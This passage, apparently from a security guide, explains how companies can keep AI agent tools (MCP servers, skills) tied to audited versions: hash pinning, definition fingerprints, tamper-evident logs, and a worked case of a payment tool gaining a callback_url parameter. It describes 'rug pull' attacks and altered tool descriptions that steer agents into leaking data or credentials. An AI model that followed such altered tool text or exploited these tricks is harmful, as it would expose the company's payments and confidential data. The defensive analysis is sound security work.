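For the fifth question, Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so changing one entry breaks the links after it. At level 3, a digital signature also lets an outsider verify the record without trusting the company's system. Payment logs should have level 3 protection, and so should the launch record, since the people with a reason to alter it may work in the same department.

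Such logging can add little delay. Nian and colleagues built a gateway that checks each call and writes a signed record, which added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from their own tools and that they haven't fully audited a deployed system. The timing is believable because other gateways are similarly fast, but 48 chosen attacks are too few to establish how well the blocking works.

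A full log also creates a risk, because it collects confidential data in one place. Nian and colleagues point out that complete records can conflict with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires organisations to limit the personal data they keep. The payments agent's log can contain invoice and supplier numbers instead of names and bank accounts. An auditor with permission can look up the names and accounts in the accounting system.

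## Keeping the approval tied to the version that was audited

The audit record for `write_report` lists the exact files that the auditor read and ran, and the approval covers only those files. If the contractor publishes a new version and the server installs it, the agent is using a tool that nobody has audited, even though the tool's name and register entry have not changed.

### What can change after approval

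**Packages** change when software installs new versions automatically. An MCP server set to the version "latest" fetches the newest package every time the agent loads it, according to Help Net Security's report on Noma's whitepaper. **Remote servers** can change without any installation, because the operator can replace the code or the tool definitions at any time. **Skills** are usually static files, which Noma considers an advantage, but a skill can send the agent to a page that changes later. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a June demonstration in which the security firm AIR waited until scanners had passed a harmless skill, then changed the outside content it pointed to. AIR is the only source for the claim that the skill reached about 26,000 agents.

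Security researchers use the term "rug pull" for a provider's malicious change to a tool that users have already approved. According to *ETDI* (2025), the attack works because client applications often remember an approved tool by its name and don't check its full definition again. *MCP-38* adds a slower variant, a series of small updates that each seem harmless. To catch this variant, the auditor should compare every new version with the specification sheet as well as with the previous version.

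Changes made without malicious intent can do damage too. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, compared two releases of GitHub's official MCP server. If a call to create a code repository doesn't include a privacy setting, version 1.4 makes the repository private, while version 1.3 makes it public. A company that went back from 1.4 to 1.3 to avoid a bug could therefore start publishing confidential code.

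### How often tools change

Four studies measured this. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) and *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked entries in MCP's official registry. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the tools themselves across published versions. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the same calls to tools while holding their versions fixed.

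| Study | Sample | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 8,900 registry entries with more than one version | Up to 11 months | 51.1% changed their description, packages or address |
| Bharti | All registry entries | 30 days | 11.9% changed; 3.3% changed their description |
| Liu and colleagues | Tools of 515 servers | First version to latest | 32.5% of the original tools changed and 22.1% disappeared |
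| Chen and colleagues | 59 tools at fixed versions | 11 weeks | 7 tools gave different responses |

Kraishan's 51.1% leaves out servers with only one version. The same servers make up about 21% of all 21,643 in the registry. Many of the changes were rewritten descriptions, but 370 servers moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

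The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so neither Kraishan nor Bharti could measure how often those change. Liu and colleagues' result is closest to what a gateway would encounter. But their servers had 18 published versions on average, so a company shouldn't expect half of its tools to change within a few months.

The seven tools in the last row matter most for an audit, because their responses changed even though the version was fixed. Three of them, which specified a dependency only as a range of versions, responded differently after Chen and colleagues reinstalled the same version.

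Kraishan's scan found dependencies not fixed to a specific version in 3.0% of 14,353 servers, or about 2.8% after correction for false alarms. This probably understates the risk, because the scan seems to count only dependencies with no version limit and doesn't cover users who set a server to "latest" on their own machines.

### What MCP provides

The Model Context Protocol has several features that help a client keep its list of tools current, but none ties a tool to its audited version.

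A server can send a **change notice** when its list of tools changes. Model Context Protocol recommends but doesn't require sending it, and only to clients that have subscribed. The notice doesn't include the changes, and a server doesn't have to send one if it changes a tool's code without changing the tool's definition.

Each list also has a **cache lifetime**, which is how long a client may reuse it. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls this a hint and allows servers to change the list before it expires. If the lifetime is five minutes, the agent could spend most of that time forming calls from a definition that the server has already replaced. A client may also keep using an expired list if the server doesn't respond. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the default lifetime in the protocol's Python library is zero, and clients may choose whether to follow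 the hints.

The list of tools can vary with the caller's authorisation but not between connections, so the company should record it using the agent's own credential, as it did for the inventory. A long list may arrive in several pages, which can have gaps or duplicates if the tools change between requests. If a list looks incomplete, the gateway should fetch it again from the start before raising an alarm.

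### Fixing the code by hash

A version number is a weak identifier, because a publisher may be able to put different files under the same number. A hash identifies the files themselves. For `write_report`, the company can replace the image name in its Docker configuration with the hash of the audited image:

```yaml
image: write-report@sha256:<hash of the audited image>
```

The container image includes the tool and its installed dependencies, so the version ranges that affected Chen and colleagues' tools no longer matter. If a company installs Python packages without a container, it can list the hash of each package, including indirect dependencies, and have the installer reject anything else. Neither method covers code that the tool downloads while it runs.

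A tool pinned to one version doesn't receive security updates. Kim and Kang found that version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database server for agents, changed data even in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 refused the same call. A company that had pinned the older version and never updated it would still have the fault. Somebody should check for new versions every month, and sooner after a security warning, and send any update through the same pipeline.

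### Hashing and holding definitions

The gateway also needs a hash of each tool's definition. This function covers the name, title, description, schemas and annotations, along with any private fields:

```python
def fingerprint(tool: dict) -> str:
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True, separators=(",", ":"))
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()
```

Sorting the keys prevents false alarms when a server sends the same fields in a different order. Small differences in preparing the text can also cause them. When Bharti first compared stored hashes with registry descriptions, 34 of the 781 mismatches were due only to blank spaces.

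It's safer to hash a tool's whole definition than to hash only selected fields. A function in the AI SDK, a library for building agents, hashes the description, input schema and title but not the annotations, according to the code shown on Socket. If a client trusts the server's annotations, changing a tool's annotation to "read-only" could switch off a confirmation prompt without changing that hash.

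The company should take the hash from the live server during the audit and store the full definition with it, since a hash shows that something changed but not what. About 4% of the verdicts from Bharti's own scanner referred to descriptions that were no longer published, and half of those verdicts were already out of date when the scanner produced them, because it had read an old copy instead of the live server.

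Each time the gateway fetches the list, it compares each tool's hash with the recorded one. If they match, the tool is available. If they differ, the gateway removes the tool from the agent's list, blocks calls to it and alerts its owner. A tool without a recorded hash stays blocked, as does every tool on a server whose list the gateway can't check. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification likewise requires every component to deny calls when an error occurs.

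In June, Totten (2026) acknowledged in *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You*, a post for the gateway vendor Zuplo, that Zuplo's gateway didn't yet block changed definitions automatically. DataStax documents a check that a company could run in its build pipeline instead. The check stores the approved definitions in a lock file. A developer who changes a definition on purpose has to update that file, so a reviewer sees the difference. A check that runs only in the pipeline won't detect a remote server that changes overnight.

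A tool can also change while a call is waiting for a person's approval. Kim and Kang had a model prepare calls under one definition, then changed the tool's default recipient while the calls awaited approval. All 12 calls used the new recipient. The gateway should store the tool's version with each request and cancel the request if the version changes.

Requiring the exact version cancels some harmless calls. In another test with six waiting calls, this rule stopped all six, while Kim and Kang's system, which analyses the effects of the new version, stopped only the three whose meaning had changed. For a company with eight payments a day, asking an employee again is much easier than maintaining such an analysis.

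### Narrowing, widening and wording

The company can sort changed definitions with the kind of solver test Progent uses for policy updates. If the new schema accepts any call the approved one rejected, the change is a widening. If it accepts no new calls and rejects some that the approved one accepted, the change is a narrowing. If both schemas accept the same calls, only the wording has changed.

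| Class | Examples for `pay_supplier` | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | The maximum falls to 300,000 cents | Run the test set again; the owner releases the tool if it passes |
| Widening | The maximum rises; a pattern disappears; the tool gains a parameter | New audit |
| Wording | The description, title or annotations change | A person reads the new text as if the model will follow it literally, then runs the test set |

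A change that fits two classes gets the stricter response. The classes cover only the tool's definition, so if the code's hash has also changed, somebody has to read the changed code whatever the class. Even an update that narrows the schema can include code that adds an upload.

A wording change needs a new audit if the new text mentions another tool, a file or an outside address, or if an annotation becomes less cautious. Even harmless changes can make the agent worse at its job. When Liu and colleagues tested 12 models on tools with simulated but realistic updates, GPT-5.4's task score fell by 13.7%.

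### An optional callback address

Suppose the developer of `pay_supplier` releases a version with one more parameter:

```json
"callback_url": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "Address to notify when the transfer is complete."
}
```

The parameter is optional, so existing calls still work, and a developer would probably call this a minor update. In a similar example from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, a train-ticket tool gained a `minPrice` parameter and a longer description. A minimum price parameter does little harm, but a callback address lets whoever controls the model choose where the tool sends payment data.

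The company handles the release as follows:

1. The pipeline builds the new version in isolation and finds that both hashes differ. The agent continues to use the old version.
2. The comparison finds a widening. The old schema rejected any call with a `callback_url`, and the new one accepts it.
3. The auditor compares the change with the specification sheet. The sheet lists two destinations, the bank and the accounting database, so a callback to any other host is an undeclared connection and blocks the launch.
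4. The owner decides whether the company needs the feature. It doesn't, because the tool already marks the invoice as paid, so the company keeps the old version and asks the developer for a release without callbacks.

If the company did want these notices, the address should be in the tool's settings, where the model can't change it. The release would then need an updated sheet and a new audit, including a sandbox run with a failed transfer to check what each notice contains.

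The existing gateway rules wouldn't have stopped misuse of the new parameter. Rule 3 allows any payment up to 500,000 cents and doesn't restrict `callback_url`, so a call with an attacker's address would pass. The gateway should also check each call against the approved schema, which rejects unlisted parameters.

### Local and remote tools

| | Local tool | Remote tool |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The company can fix it by hash | The operator can change it at any time |
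| Definition | Normally changes only with a new version | Can change whenever the gateway fetches the list |
| Meaning of a matching hash | The files are the ones that the auditor examined | The definition is the same, but the code may not be |

If `pay_supplier` ran on its developer's server, the developer could add a callback to the code without adding a parameter. The definition's hash would stay the same, so the gateway would not report a change. Kim and Kang found a real case in which two releases of a reference Git server behaved differently under the same definition. The older release let an argument create a file, and the newer one refused the same call.

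This limitation affects many servers. *Ads for Agents* (2026), a census from November, counted 332,130 servers that were available only remotely, 151,497 only as local packages, and 21,129 in both forms. About two-thirds offered no package that a customer could pin by hash, though the census doesn't measure how much people use these servers.

Copying the definitions doesn't solve this, because the calls still go to the original server. Vercel's *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* presents a program that saves a server's definitions in the company's own code, so that the model never reads altered text. *ETDI* and Sharif's *MCPS* (2026) propose signed definitions, which would prove who published a definition but not which code runs behind it. Sharif's proposal was an individual draft due to expire in September, and isn't part of MCP.

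A company can get some evidence of whether a tool's remote code has changed by repeating old tests. Chen and colleagues store a tool's responses to a set of test calls at approval, then later send some of the same calls again and compare the responses. With 32 randomly chosen calls, their strictest check accepted a replaced tool in only 0.6% of trials when the stored calls could reveal the difference. For two other tools, none of the stored calls could reveal it, and the replacements always passed. The method also can't detect a server that responds as before but sends a copy of the data elsewhere. For a payment tool, the test calls should be ones it must refuse, such as a payment for an invoice that is already paid.

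### What triggers a new audit

Some triggers come from the tool and others from the company's own decisions. The company should audit a tool again when:

- the hash of its code, its container or any dependency changes;
- its schema widens, or its new wording meets one of the conditions above;
- its server moves to a different host or gets a new owner;
- a page that a skill depends on changes;
- it tries to make a connection that the sandbox or firewall blocks, or its responses to the stored test calls change;
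- the company gives it a new credential, or gives the agent another tool that completes a dangerous combination;
- the review date in the audit record passes.

In Bharti's test on registry descriptions, rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and it couldn't cover new servers. Bharti instead recommends checking whenever a hash changes and rechecking everything regularly, much like ClawHub's daily rescans. A company with only a few tools can compare every definition with the audited version each time the agent starts.

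### Restrictions that hold when the audit is out of date

Some changes will go unnoticed for a while, so the company should know which limits don't depend on the audited code.

| Restriction | If the code of `pay_supplier` has changed |
|---|---|
| The bank key permits only single transfers from one account | Holds, because the bank enforces it |
| The tool can connect only to approved destinations | Holds for a local tool; the company can't restrict a remote server's connections |
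| The gateway blocks calls above 5,000 euros | Limits the amount in the call, but the new code could transfer a different amount |
| The tool checks the invoice and the daily total | May no longer work |

The last two rows show a serious gap. The worst daily loss is 20,000 euros only if the tool counts its own payments correctly, and changed code might not count them at all. If the bank offers a daily limit for the account or the key, the company should also set that limit to 20,000 euros. It could also keep only enough money in the account for a few days' payments.

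For a remote tool, the company controls little beyond the data it sends and the permissions it grants. Totten recommends keeping credentials at the gateway, where the model can't access them, so that a rewritten description can't make the agent reveal them. This doesn't protect a credential that the gateway passes to the remote server, so that credential should permit as little as possible and expire soon.
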